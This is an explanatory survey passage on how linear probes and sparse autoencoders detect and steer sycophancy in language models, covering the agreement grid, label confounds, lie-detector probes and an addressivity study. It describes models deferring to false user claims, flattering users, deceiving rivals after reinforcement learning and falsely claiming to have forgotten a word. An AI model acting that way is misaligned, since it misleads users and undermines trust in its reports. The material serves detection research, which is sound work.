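# Sparse autoencoder features and supervised probes for separating sycophancy from truthfulness

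## What has to be separated, and the two tools for doing it

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them more than the facts warrant. If a user writes "I believe 18 − 12 = 5" and asks what the model thinks, a model that agrees has deferred to a mistake. If another user writes that 18 − 12 = 6, the model is right to agree. Both replies repeat the user's claim, but anyone can check the arithmetic to see which one was deference. On a legal or medical question, there may be nobody available who knows the answer, so the two kinds of reply look alike.

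Researchers therefore look inside the model, at the numbers it computes on the way to a reply. If a model can subtract but still says 5, those numbers may contain some trace of the conflict even when the text does not. Researchers have two main tools for finding it. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained without labels to break the model's activity into a large dictionary of parts, in the hope that some part will correspond to sycophancy. Researchers disagree about which tool works better, partly because they sometimes have different tasks in mind.

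### The agreement grid

The subtraction example comes from Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, who sort replies by whether the model agrees with the user and whether its answer is correct. Write $c$ for the user's claim, $y$ for the model's answer and $y^*$ for the true answer. That gives four cells:

| | Correct ($y = y^*$) | Incorrect ($y \neq y^*$) |
|---|---|---|
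| Agrees ($y = c$) | Genuine agreement: user says 6, model says 6 | Sycophantic agreement: user says 5, model says 5 |
| Disagrees ($y \neq c$) | Correct disagreement: user says 5, model says 6 | Incorrect disagreement: user says 6, model says 5 |

Praise is a third variable, and it can accompany any of the four. "You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 5" is both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise, while the same compliment before a correct answer is only sycophantic praise. Praise can't be checked against a correct answer the way agreement can, because whether a compliment is deserved depends on who receives it and for what. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore count all exaggerated praise as sycophantic, and they cast the user as a mathematics professor at Caltech so that calling them brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18 is clearly exaggerated. They also include remarks such as "You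 are not exceptional", so that a detector can't succeed just by picking out replies that comment on the user.

The grid alone does not distinguish deference from ignorance. A model that cannot subtract might say 5 whatever the user claimed. So Vennemeyer and colleagues first put each question neutrally, with no user opinion, and keep it only if the model passes two tests. The log-probability of the true answer must exceed that of the best rival $y^{(2)}$ by at least 1.0,

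$$\log p(y^* \mid \text{neutral}) - \log p(y^{(2)} \mid \text{neutral}) \geq 1.0,$$

which makes the true answer about 2.7 times as probable as the rival. And at least 80% of 50 sampled answers must be correct. The sampling test is probably the stricter of the two, since an answer with a probability of 0.8 is already at least four times as likely as any competitor.

Other groups filter questions differently, which changes what remains in the sample. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, keep only the multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly without a stated opinion and wrongly with one. This suits their aim of tracing how an opinion travels through the network, because every remaining item is a case of real deference, but it leaves no genuine agreement for comparison. In the related field of lie detection, von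 Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, sample five answers under an ordinary helpful-assistant prompt and treat a consistent stance as the model's "default belief", discarding questions where that belief conflicts with the facts. All these filters establish how a model answers without pressure from a user, but leave open what it represents under that pressure.

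### Reading the residual stream with labels

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised the name "residual stream" for these vectors. Each layer reads from the vector and adds its own result back. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each token separately. Leaving out some normalisation,

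$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}.$$

At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the token embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. In Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, it has 4,096 dimensions. Its individual coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would give the same model. So researchers look for a property such as "this answer is false" along a direction, which is a weighted combination of all the coordinates.

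A linear probe is one way to find such a direction. The researcher collects activations $h$ from many replies, labels each reply 1 or 0 for the property of interest, and fits a logistic regression:

$$p(\text{label} = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

Training finds the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that make the labels most probable under this formula, usually with a penalty that keeps $w$ small. The vector $w$ is the probe's direction.

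The difference-in-means direction needs no fitting at all. One averages the activations of the positive examples, averages those of the negative examples, and subtracts:

$$w = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x).$$

The score of a new activation is again $h \cdot w$. Vennemeyer and colleagues use this method and read $h$ at the final token because agreement is a property of the whole reply.

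Difference in means and logistic regression can return different directions from the same data, and *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses hypothetical data to explain why. The following is a two-dimensional version with invented numbers. Suppose the model stores truth along $(1, 0)$, with value $+1$ or $-1$, and an irrelevant feature, such as topic, along $(0.6, 0.8)$, with values spread evenly between $-2$ and $2$ for both true and false statements. The topic averages out of the difference in means, which therefore points along the truth direction, $(1, 0)$. But scores along that direction equal truth plus 0.6 times topic, so a false statement with a high topic value can score above a true one with a low topic value. Logistic regression without a penalty instead tilts towards $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to the topic direction and separates true from false statements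 perfectly.

The tilted direction is the better detector here, but it is a worse description of where the model represents truth, and adding it to the activations also shifts the topic. To use the difference in means for detection, Marks and Tegmark multiply it by the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix, which produces much the same tilt. They leave out this correction when the data may change, because a tilt fitted to one set of topics may not suit another.

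### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations alone. Nobody tells it what sycophancy is. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, an encoder turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f(x)$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f(x) = \text{act}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

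The function act sets small or negative entries to zero. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0.$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term counts the non-zero entries of $f(x)$ and multiplies the count by $\lambda$, which pushes the SAE to rebuild each activation from few parts. Earlier SAEs, including those in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), penalize the total size of the entries instead of the number that are non-zero.

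Each entry of $f(x)$ corresponds to one latent. A latent consists of a row of the encoder, which determines when and how strongly it fires, and a column of the decoder, which is the direction it contributes when it fires. Many papers call these units "features". Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latent" and reserve "feature" for the properties that the language model is supposed to represent. The distinction is worth keeping because researchers dispute whether a given latent matches any such property.

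The width of a dictionary is the number of latents it has. In Gemma Scope, widths range from about 16,000 to about 1 million. At Anthropic, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, which in the widest dictionary is less than one in 100,000. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the latents could miss up to 35% of it. In the widest dictionary, about 65% of the latents never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

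Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe an SAE as "a set of linear probes without known labels". Like a probe, an encoder row with its threshold is a linear classifier. But a probe learns its direction from labels somebody chose, while an SAE learns its directions by compressing activations, so a person has to work out afterwards what each latent represents. The two tools can also be combined. An SAE probe is a classifier that takes latents as input instead of raw activations, and a $k$-sparse one may use only $k$ of them. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, use such probes to study two distortions, splitting and absorption. In splitting, a wider dictionary divides one latent into several. In absorption, a specific latent takes over a general one's direction, and the general latent stops firing.

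### Scoring a detector and steering a model

The usual score for a detector of either kind is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. If two sycophantic replies score 0.9 and 0.6 and two non-sycophantic replies score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the detector does no better than guessing. A value near 0 means the detector ranks almost every pair backwards, which takes as much information as ranking them correctly.

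An AUROC depends heavily on which negatives go into it. Vennemeyer and colleagues score sycophantic agreement against everything else. In a grid with equal numbers in every cell, a detector that registers only agreement ranks sycophantic agreement above every disagreement, which makes up two thirds of the negatives, and ties it with genuine agreement, the other third. Its AUROC is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.5 \approx 0.83$, which is respectable even though the detector cannot tell sycophantic from genuine agreement. That failure shows up only when the comparison is restricted to the two agreeing cells, where the AUROC is 0.5.

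Steering tests a direction by using it. With a probe or difference-in-means direction, the researcher adds a multiple of $w$ to the residual stream while the model is running,

$$h' = h + \alpha w,$$

and watches whether the behaviour becomes more common (positive $\alpha$) or rarer (negative $\alpha$). With an SAE, the researcher clamps a latent to a chosen value $\alpha$, decodes, and adds back the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to rebuild. Templeton and colleagues clamped a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum, and Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. The procedure sounds more elaborate than vector addition, but the algebra collapses. If $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, everything else cancels and the result is

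$$x' = x + (\alpha - f_i(x))\, d_i.$$

Clamping is therefore also vector addition, with a dose that depends on how active the latent already was.

Such interventions can have strong, repeatable effects. In a LLaMA-2 model, Marks and Tegmark added their truth direction to the activations of false statements, which closed 85% of the gap between how the model treated false and true statements. Subtracting the direction from the activations of true statements closed 97%. *MURANO* (2026), which presents a software package for experiments of this kind, reports reproducing these results at 88% and 98%.

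### When two labels are one label

A probe learns which concept to detect only from its labels, and labels for different concepts can mark the same examples. Consider a set of 200 prompts in which every user claim is false. The model agrees with the user in 100 of them and gives the right answer in the other 100. A researcher labels the first 100 replies "sycophantic", trains a probe, and gets 100% accuracy. But those are also exactly the replies in which the model agrees and the replies in which its answer is incorrect. The probe might be detecting deference, mere agreement, or any kind of error. Neither more data of this sort nor a better classifier can determine which.

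The four cells show what is missing:

| Cell | Agrees | Answer incorrect | User's claim false | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Genuine agreement | yes | no | no | no |
| Correct disagreement | no | no | yes | no |
| Incorrect disagreement | no | yes | no | no |

The 200 prompts fill only the rows for sycophantic agreement and correct disagreement, and in those two rows the columns "agrees", "answer incorrect" and "sycophantic agreement" are identical. With all four rows present, no two columns match. With 50 replies in each cell, a detector of bare agreement wrongly flags the 50 genuine agreements, and a detector of bare error wrongly flags the 50 incorrect disagreements, so the accuracy of each falls from 100% to 75%. Somebody usually has to write the incorrect disagreements, because a model that has passed the knowledge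 filter will rarely contradict a user who is right.

Published datasets have such gaps. In the sycophancy data of *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the user presses a true or a false claim on the assistant, and the assistant agrees with a byte-identical reply in both cases. This is careful design in one respect, because a probe can't use the reply's wording to tell the cases apart. But the data contain only the two agreeing rows, where "sycophantic" and "the user's claim is false" are the same label. A probe that does well on these data may be detecting users' false claims, and might fire just as readily when the model corrects them.

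*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this situation "perfect aliasing" and tests it in a small game where a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit always equals the answer the game prescribes. Jayabahu took a version of Gemma-2-9B that reinforcement learning had taught to deceive rivals and trained a probe to read the truth using ally trials alone. On rival trials, that probe scored an AUROC of 0.006, which means its predictions were almost perfectly inverted. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score did not mean the truth was missing from the model. The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels. The inversion also does not occur in every model. In two models that gave rivals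 the same answer every time, the ally-only probe scored 0.815 and 0.969.

The lie detectors that von Klinski and colleagues tested were confounded by instruction-following. In one test, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the probes from earlier work scored below 0.4, so they tended to rate wrong answers that followed the instruction as truer than correct answers that broke it. Agreeing with a user is similar to following an instruction, so a truth probe with this flaw could easily classify sycophantic agreement as honest.

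To fix this, they added training questions on which the system prompt demands the wrong answer. The new probe scored 1.000 on the formatting test, as expected, since they built its training data to break that link. Its score of 0.976 on the role-play data is better evidence. There, true and false answers are both given in the same role, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or another believer in something false. The best earlier probe scored 0.901. Even so, on a newer model, Gemma 4, one of the older probes passed all the confound tests but scored 0.171 on the role-play data, so separating the labels one has thought of does not take care of the others.

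Researchers with a full grid must also choose which cells to subtract from the sycophantic one. Suppose the model stores agreement and error as two directions that add. Subtracting the mean of the other three cells from the sycophantic mean leaves two thirds of the agreement direction, because all the sycophantic replies agree and only a third of the others do. Subtracting the mean of the genuine agreement cell alone removes the agreement direction entirely, but the result no longer distinguishes sycophantic agreement from other errors.

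SAEs face the same difficulty in their training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in the training activations, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. SAEs have an advantage here because their training text is usually so broad that agreement and error will seldom coincide as neatly as they do in 200 hand-made prompts. A researcher who then uses those 200 prompts to pick the "sycophancy latent" loses that advantage.

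### Three meanings of "clean"

People who claim that one tool separates sycophancy from truthfulness more cleanly than another are conflating three properties, and a tool can have any one of them without the other two.

A separation may be clean in the sense that the detector's score rises for sycophantic agreement but does not change for genuine agreement, praise or plain error. The filled grid tests this directly.

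The separation may also be clean in the sense that it survives distribution shift, when the detector is used on a different kind of data from what it was trained on. The data might change from subtraction to geography, or from one-line claims to a long argument with an insistent user. Good results on familiar data are weak evidence that the separation will survive such a shift. Jayabahu compared two probes on an instructed Llama-3.1-8B, one refitted to a particular system prompt and one carried over unchanged from another prompt. Both were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the carried-over probe scored 0.986.

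A separation can also be clean in the sense that intervening on it changes the target behaviour and leaves the others alone. Vennemeyer and colleagues measure this selectivity by dividing the change in the target behaviour, in percentage points, by the largest change in any other behaviour they measure. They set the divisor to at least one point so that tiny side effects don't produce enormous ratios. If steering cuts sycophantic agreement by 12 points and the largest side effect is a 3-point drop in genuine agreement, the selectivity is 4. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a direction that was meant for sycophancy but captured agreement in general. Applying it under a neutral prompt reduced the model's agreement with correct statements of hard fact by 30%, compared with 3% under the casual prompt used to produce the direction's training data.

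Detection and intervention can part company completely. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted linear probes for the birth years of well-known people in Llama-2-7B. These were regression probes, which predict a number instead of a class. Along each principal axis of the activations, such a probe assigns the weight

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda / n},$$

where cov is the covariance between the activation along that axis and the birth year, $\sigma^2$ is the variance along the axis, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With no penalty, an axis along which the activations barely vary can receive an enormous weight on the strength of a chance correlation. The unpenalised probe predicted birth years more accurately on its own data than the penalised one (a squared error of 0.067 against 0.251). Yet when Emneby and colleagues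 transplanted the value along its direction from one person to another, the model's answers were as far from the intended decade as with no intervention at all, an error of 13.7. The penalised probe, whose strength they had chosen for its effect on the model, brought that down to 7.1.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a related split for truth. It compared one general truth direction with 14 domain-specific directions, including one for sycophancy, and found that the domain-specific ones changed the model's behaviour substantially more. The paper suggests that a general direction may be enough for monitoring, but that reliable intervention appears to need domain-specific ones.

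## The case for dictionary features, and how a latent is chosen

A probe trained on 200 prompts in which every user is wrong can't separate deference from agreement, because its labels don't distinguish them. The case for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is that they are trained without labels, so the choice of labelled examples can't merge the two properties. If a model has one direction for flattery and another for agreement, and ordinary text often contains either without the other, an SAE can reconstruct the activations with fewer active latents by giving each direction its own latent. It can do this even if no researcher has thought of the distinction.

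### What an unlabelled dictionary offers

Templeton and colleagues give saved effort as one reason to prefer a dictionary to probes. One training run produces millions of latents, and finding a relevant one usually takes a few well-chosen prompts, whereas a probe may need a purpose-built dataset for each concept.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" also argues that a dictionary can reveal concepts nobody would have thought to label. One precedent is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers first assumed that it would represent each piece as black or white, but it represented pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A dictionary would not have started from the wrong assumption. The paper's own example comes from asking Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word. The model says it has, although it can't. One latent active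 just before the reply represents internal conflicts and dilemmas, and few people would have thought to train a probe for dilemmas to investigate a false claim of forgetting. Clamping this latent to twice its maximum activation made Claude reveal the word and explain that it could not forget.

Latents can also be easier to interpret. A person can look at the texts on which a latent fires most strongly, and a language model can write a description of them. For four latents, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate roughly 1,000 activations per latent against such a description, and the texts with strong activations all fitted it well. The team chose these latents because they were easy to interpret, so we can't infer from this result how interpretable a typical latent is.

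A researcher can read a probe direction in the same way, and Templeton and colleagues tried it. They took the few positive and negative examples that had led them to a latent, subtracted the activations of one group from those of the other, and looked at the texts that scored highest along the resulting direction. They could not interpret any of these directions, and in most cases steering with them failed even where steering with the latent worked. The comparison is fair for a handful of prompts, but it provides little evidence about a probe trained on hundreds of examples. The subtraction also captures other differences between the prompts, such as wording, length and topic, which only more examples can average out. Templeton and colleagues limit their conclusion to the few-example case.

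The remaining argument concerns SAE probes, the classifiers that take latents as input. A probe on raw activations can use any direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, including meaningless directions that happen to fit the training sample. If latents correspond to properties that the model represents, a classifier limited to a few latents has to rely on meaningful properties. This limit is an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others. A good inductive bias should reduce overfitting, which is learning patterns in the training sample that do not recur in new data.

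Two observations from Claude 3 Sonnet make it plausible that latents capture something general. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text alone, yet some latents also fired on images of the same subject. For example, the latent for security flaws in code responded to photographs of people bypassing security measures. The latents also worked on conversations in the format Claude uses with its users, although the training text contained none.

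### The sycophantic-praise latent

The best-known latent in this area, which Templeton and colleagues named "sycophantic praise", comes from the same study, published by Anthropic in May 2024. They found it in the dictionary of about 1 million latents. They searched mainly by writing prompts about a concept and seeing which latents fired. Single prompts tended to bring up latents for punctuation or particular words, so they often used sets of prompts and kept only the latents that fired on all of them. They often added negative prompts and discarded any latent that fired on those.

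The texts that activate the praise latent most strongly read like film subtitles in which someone grovels to a ruler. One speaker toasts Nero as the greatest and most popular of emperors, another tells a master that "your wisdom is unquestionable", and a third addresses "your Czarness".

One test of the latent used a message from a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Normally Claude replied that the saying is an old idiom that dates to at least the 1800s. With the latent clamped to five times its maximum activation, Claude called the saying brilliant, said it was humbled and told the user that they were "an unmatched genius".

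This was an important demonstration at the time because an SAE trained on a production model, without labels, had produced a latent that people could recognise as flattery and that made the model flatter the user. But the demonstration used only one prompt, which can't separate praise from agreement. The user falsely claims to have written a saying, and the steered reply both exaggerates the compliment and accepts the claim. A good saying that the user really had written would have made a better test, because praise could then have increased without any falsehood. The subtitle texts also don't show that the latent fires when Claude itself is about to defer. Templeton and colleagues make a similar point about deception, that knowing about lies is different from telling them, and they warn against reading much into the mere existence of such latents.

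They also report two other latents from the dictionary of 34 million, a "yeah, me too" latent that fires when one speaker shares another's situation and one for sarcastic praise. On the agreement grid, none of the three represents sycophantic agreement, since none of the published examples shows a model endorsing a claim it can otherwise identify as false.

### Do latents separate concepts?

Examples like these can always be lucky finds. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured separation across whole dictionaries. They took texts sorted into $k$ concepts and recorded how strongly each unit responded to each concept. Write $f_i$ for the distribution of a unit's activations on texts of concept $i$, $M$ for the average of the $k$ distributions, and $H$ for entropy in bits, which measures how spread out a distribution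 is. The unit's separability is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}.$$

A unit that responds identically to every concept scores 0, and a unit whose responses never overlap scores 1. Suppose a latent is either on or off, and is on for 90% of sports articles and 10% of business articles. Averaged over the two topics, it is on half the time, so $H(M) = 1$. Each topic's distribution has an entropy of about 0.47, so $D = \sqrt{1 - 0.47} \approx 0.73$.

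Fereidouni and colleagues averaged this score over all the units in a layer of Gemma-2-2B, then over all the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries for that model:

| Texts sorted by | Raw neurons | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topic | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotion | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia category | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
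| Type of named entity | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The latents do better in every case, and the wider dictionary does better by a larger margin. Latents also make it easier to remove a concept. Fereidouni and colleagues damped each unit in proportion to how typical its current activation was of the target concept, then measured how much more accuracy fell on the target than on other concepts. Latents gave the more selective result in 38 of 40 comparisons. When the researchers switched whole units off instead, latents did better in only 19 of 40.

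There are two reasons to discount the separability scores. First, sparsity can inflate them. Fereidouni and colleagues assign a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all come from a single concept, so a latent that fired once in the dataset would count as perfectly separated. Wide dictionaries probably contain many such latents, which could account for some of the gain. Second, the study compares latents with "raw neurons", meaning individual coordinates of the model's activations, and nobody who favours probes expects those to represent concepts. The study therefore supports the claim that latents are better units than coordinates, but leaves open whether they are better than a trained direction.

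None of the five datasets concerns sycophancy. The closest is probably emotion, where the latents gain least. The score also requires texts already sorted by concept, which *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) lists as the main limitation of such scores.

### Picking by description

Even with a perfect dictionary, a person has to pick which of its thousands or millions of latents represents sycophancy, and that choice can bring back the problems that training without labels avoided.

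The quickest way to choose a latent is to search the automatic descriptions. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, a study of how written-out reasoning affects sycophancy. Their main finding is that reasoning before answering usually makes a model less likely to adopt the user's suggested answer, but when the model does adopt it, the reasoning may contain invented facts or faulty arithmetic that disguise the deference. To track this behaviour inside the models, they searched Neuronpedia, a public database of latents, for "sycophantic" and took the 50 closest matches for each of three models.

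Some of the matches look right, such as "people pleasing" and "insincerity or flattery" for Qwen2.5-7B and "receiving compliments" for Llama-3.1-8B. But the Llama list also contains "presidential", "tragic", "cultural" and two latents described as "Democratic", and the Qwen list contains "fierce" and "leadership". A search over descriptions returns the 50 nearest matches even if fewer than 50 latents are relevant.

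Feng and colleagues then divided each piece of reasoning into 100 segments and tracked the selected latents across them. When reasoning turned a sycophantic answer into an unbiased one, the latents were active early and dropped sharply within the first half. When the answer ended up sycophantic, they stayed active for longer, and some grew stronger. This fits the result of a separate method in the study, which estimates the model's leaning towards each answer from its intermediate layers. But with "Democratic" in the set, it is hard to say what the drop in activity measures, and 50 latents picked at random from the same layer would be a useful comparison. Feng and colleagues describe this analysis as illustrative, not as independent evidence.

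Another way to choose latents is to start from an existing steering vector. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* sets out to decompose such vectors into latents and look for interpretable ones. This may help explain a vector, but the vector came from contrasting examples, so any confound in those examples is likely to appear among its latents.

### Picking by contrast: the addressivity study

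Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) make the most systematic use of SAEs on sycophancy so far in *No Matter Who You Are*. They pick latents using contrast sets, which are two groups of prompts that differ in one respect. They wanted to know why sycophancy grows when developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. They borrow the term "addressivity", the quality of being directed at somebody, from the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin. They hypothesise that post-training teaches a model both to recognise that it is speaking to someone and to satisfy that person, and that the combination produces sycophancy.

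They looked for latents that respond to three signs of an addressee:

| Sign | Positive set | Negative set |
|---|---|---|
| Template | The chat format the model was trained on | Five unfamiliar formats |
| Context | Instructions to reply, such as "Respond to what the user says" | Instructions to continue the text |
| Pronoun | "I think the answer is B" | "My friend thinks the answer is B" |

The prompts came from four datasets of social conversation, trivia questions and practical requests, with 500 items from each. For the context and pronoun sets, a language model checked that each reply did what was intended, such as answering the message rather than extending it. Sun and colleagues averaged each latent's activation over the tokens of each reply, then subtracted the latent's mean on the negative set from its mean on the positive set.

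The latent with the largest difference became the positive latent, and the one with the most negative difference became the negative latent. This method computes the difference-in-means direction over latents instead of raw coordinates, then keeps only one entry for each sign.

To choose among layers, they removed each candidate direction from everything the model writes to its residual stream and tested whether the model could still tell who was being spoken to in a four-person chat. They kept the layer where removing the direction reduced this ability most. They did this for the base and post-trained versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, except that template latents make sense only for the post-trained versions.

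Sun and colleagues then steered with the latents and measured sycophancy on three benchmarks. In SycophancyEval, the model answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad academic exam, then faces an objection to its answer. The score is how often a correct answer becomes incorrect. ELEPHANT covers advice and moral judgement. One part uses posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" (AITA) where the forum judged the poster to be in the wrong. The score is how much more often the model emotionally validates the poster, or accepts the poster's framing of events, than human respondents do. In SYCON Bench, the user repeatedly disagrees with the model in a debate. The score is the turn at which the model first abandons its assigned position, so a higher number is better. Sun and colleagues left base models out of this benchmark because they can't sustain such a debate.

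The context latents had the strongest effects overall:

| Model | Steering | Correct answers abandoned | AITA validation | AITA framing | Turn of first reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, post-trained | none | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 3.18 |
| | positive latent | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 2.39 |
| | negative latent | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 3.76 |
| Llama, post-trained | none | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 2.77 |
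| | positive latent | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 2.17 |
| | negative latent | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 3.46 |
| Gemma, base | none | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.35 | n/a |
| | positive latent | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.35 | n/a |
| | negative latent | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.35 | n/a |
| Llama, base | none | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.34 | n/a |
| | positive latent | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.32 | n/a |
| | negative latent | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.35 | n/a |

Across all three signs, 58 of 60 comparisons in the post-trained Gemma and 54 of 60 in the post-trained Llama were statistically significant in the expected direction. In the base models, the counts were 0 of 32 for Gemma and 4 of 32 for Llama. The post-trained Llama count is slightly inflated because its positive template and positive pronoun latents are the same, so ten of the 60 comparisons appear twice.

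The contrast between base and post-trained models is less clear than those counts suggest. For each latent, Sun and colleagues used the strength that gave the largest effect while keeping exam accuracy within 5% of normal, and these strengths differ widely. They steered the post-trained Gemma with its positive context latent at a strength of 70, and the base Gemma at 7. That tenfold difference alone could produce a difference in response. But strength doesn't explain the whole contrast. With the positive pronoun latent, the strengths were 5 and 7, and AITA validation still rose from 0.50 to 0.62 in the post-trained model while barely changing in the base model.

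Another experiment steers both the base and post-trained versions with one latent taken from the base model. The model had to reply "Yes" or "No" to a user's incorrect answer. Steering raised the share of "Yes" replies by 36 percentage points in the post-trained Gemma and by 3 in the base version. In Llama, the share hardly changed in either version, although the post-trained model's internal preference for "Yes" grew. On a two-option version of the AITA posts, both post-trained models shifted more than their base versions. Post-training seems to strengthen the link between addressing someone and deferring to them, more clearly in Gemma than in Llama.

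Sun and colleagues also steered with random latents at the same layers and strengths, and report no comparable effect. For AITA validation in Gemma, that is plainly right: random latents left the score between 0.47 and 0.52, and the context latent took it to 0.81. The debate results in Llama are less convincing. There, random latents at the strength used for the positive template latent brought the first reversal forward from turn 3.35 to turn 2.22 on average, whereas the template latent itself moved it only from 2.77 to 2.63. (The baselines differ because the random test used a subset of 100 items.)

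In the last experiment, base Gemma models were trained to address a user called "John" instead of "user". The resulting models were about as sycophantic towards people with other names as towards John, which suggests that what matters is having an addressee rather than who the addressee is.

The study leaves a gap in separating sycophancy from truthfulness because SycophancyEval's score counts only correct answers that the model gives up. A model that had started rejecting correct objections along with incorrect ones would look less sycophantic. Sun and colleagues checked that negative steering leaves general instruction-following and conversational quality nearly unchanged, but neither check measures whether the model still agrees with users who are right.

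### Contrast sets are labels

Sorting prompts into positive and negative sets labels them. The SAE was trained without these labels, but the choice of latent depends entirely on them, so a confound in the sets can also confound the choice.

The shared latent in Llama is a possible instance. One set compares a familiar chat format with unfamiliar ones, the other compares "I think" with "my friend thinks", and both lead to latent 20176. This latent may respond to the presence of an addressee, as the hypothesis would predict. But the averages are over the model's own replies, which may differ between the sets in other ways. Given its usual format or a first-person opinion, the model may write more in the style of an assistant. To guard against accidents of wording, Sun and colleagues repeated the selection of the context and pronoun latents with new phrasings and recovered the same latents every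 time. The choice is therefore stable, but it could still reflect some other difference that the old and new sets have in common.

The risk is greater for the latent that Sun and colleagues treat as representing sycophancy itself. To find it, they told the model that the user believed an incorrect exam answer, asked whether the user was right, and compared the latents on "Yes" replies with those on "No" replies. Because every claim in the set is false, a latent for deference would score well, but so would one for agreement or for the word "Yes". The AITA version has the same problem, because the forum had judged every poster to be at fault. They report that removing an addressivity latent reduces the sycophancy latent's activation by 98% in the post-trained Llama on exam questions, but this result may reflect how readily the model says "Yes". Adding users whose answers are correct would separate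 these explanations, since a latent for deference should stay inactive when the model says "Yes" to a correct answer.

Selecting by the largest mean difference also favours latents that fire strongly over those that discriminate well. Suppose one latent averages 50 on the positive set and 45 on the negative set, with a wide spread in both, while another averages 3 on the positive set and is always zero on the negative set. The first is selected because its difference is 5 rather than 3, although the second could be a far better detector.

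### When the description is wrong

Defenders of dictionary features say researchers can deal with confounded contrast sets by reading the texts that activate a latent most strongly. If those texts are all about the word "yes", the researcher can discard the latent. This safeguard works only if the top texts are a good guide to what the latent does.

Researchers usually name a latent after the texts that activate it most strongly, then confirm the name by steering at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tested this procedure by steering over a range of strengths in both directions and checking at each point whether the output was still coherent.

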